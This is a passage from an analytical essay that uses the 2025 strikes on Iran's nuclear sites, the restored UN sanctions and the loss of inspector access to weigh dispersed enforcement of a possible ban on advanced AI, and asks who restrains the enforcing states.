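The Israeli and American attacks on Iran in June 2025 are the closest recent test of sabotage by individual states. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Israel attacked the next day. Over 12 days it killed senior commanders and more than a dozen nuclear scientists, wrecked the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and damaged uranium-processing facilities at Isfahan. It could not reach the centrifuges at Fordow, which were deep under a mountain. On 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

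The attacks badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but officials disagreed about how long the delay would last. An early American intelligence assessment put it at a few months, and the Pentagon said in July that it was closer to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the atomic agency, thought Iran could be enriching again within months. Iranian authorities counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

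On 2 July a new law suspended Iran's cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors who had stayed through the war left two days later. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on terms for a return. But Britain, France and Germany had already begun a process that restored United Nations sanctions at the end of that month, and Iran later declared the Cairo terms void.

The sanctions on Iran were a test of outcasting. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, they were to return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Russia and China still refused to recognise the restored sanctions. China was buying about nine-tenths of Iran's oil exports, and the rule could not force it to stop.

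Before the attacks, inspectors regularly measured Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. A year after the attacks, outsiders knew that Iran had lost many of its centrifuges, but they could not check where its uranium was because inspectors had returned only to Bushehr. By the agency's rule of thumb, the 440 kilograms that inspectors could no longer verify would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched the material further.

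The result for deterrence by sabotage was mixed. States destroyed much of a suspect programme without a world army or a treaty permitting force, which counts against the claim that only a central power could do so. But Israel had threatened to attack for years, and this had not deterred Iran from enriching uranium close to weapons grade. The attacks also ended inspectors' partial view of the programme, so future strikes would depend even more on national spies. This problem could be worse for AI, since an attack can destroy a data centre but leaves the researchers' knowledge and any hidden copies of their model intact.

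### Who restrains the enforcers

None of these arrangements does away with general coercive power. Israel and the United States had bombers long before June 2025, and the countries that can hurt others most by closing their markets would have that power without a ban. Dispersed enforcement mostly uses power that states already have. This is an advantage over a world army, because the ban creates no new force that could seize a parliament, and states can still combine against an enforcer that goes too far. Deudney's union would reduce the total amount of coercive power, since every member would dismantle its ready nuclear weapons.

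Yet there are fewer enforcers than the word "dispersed" suggests. Only the United States had both the bombs and the aircraft needed to reach Fordow. Israel, the other enforcer, has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had an undeclared arsenal that Schell, in The Nation, put at perhaps 200 warheads. The Security Council authorised neither country to attack, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution condemning it. A small state in Iran's position would see little difference between a world policeman and a superpower acting on its own authority.

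The restraints on such a power are mostly those that apply to its other wars. It may fear retaliation, or need bases in countries that object. These restraints work well when the target is strong. They would probably stop the United States from bombing a Chinese data centre, even if China were violating the prohibition. For the same reason, no group of states could safely punish a serious American violation. Bass expects some Chinese nationalists to hope that China will one day decide which countries to cast out. If that happened, China could use the same methods to enforce whatever prohibitions it preferred.

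Domestic law offers another restraint, though a weak one so far. On 27 June 2025 the US Senate voted 53 to 47 to reject a resolution that would have required the president to obtain congressional approval for further attacks on Iran. Deudney's parallel constitutions are meant to address this problem by making leaders obtain someone else's consent before using their most dangerous weapons. But the strongest states would have to adopt them voluntarily, and an American president can still order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement.
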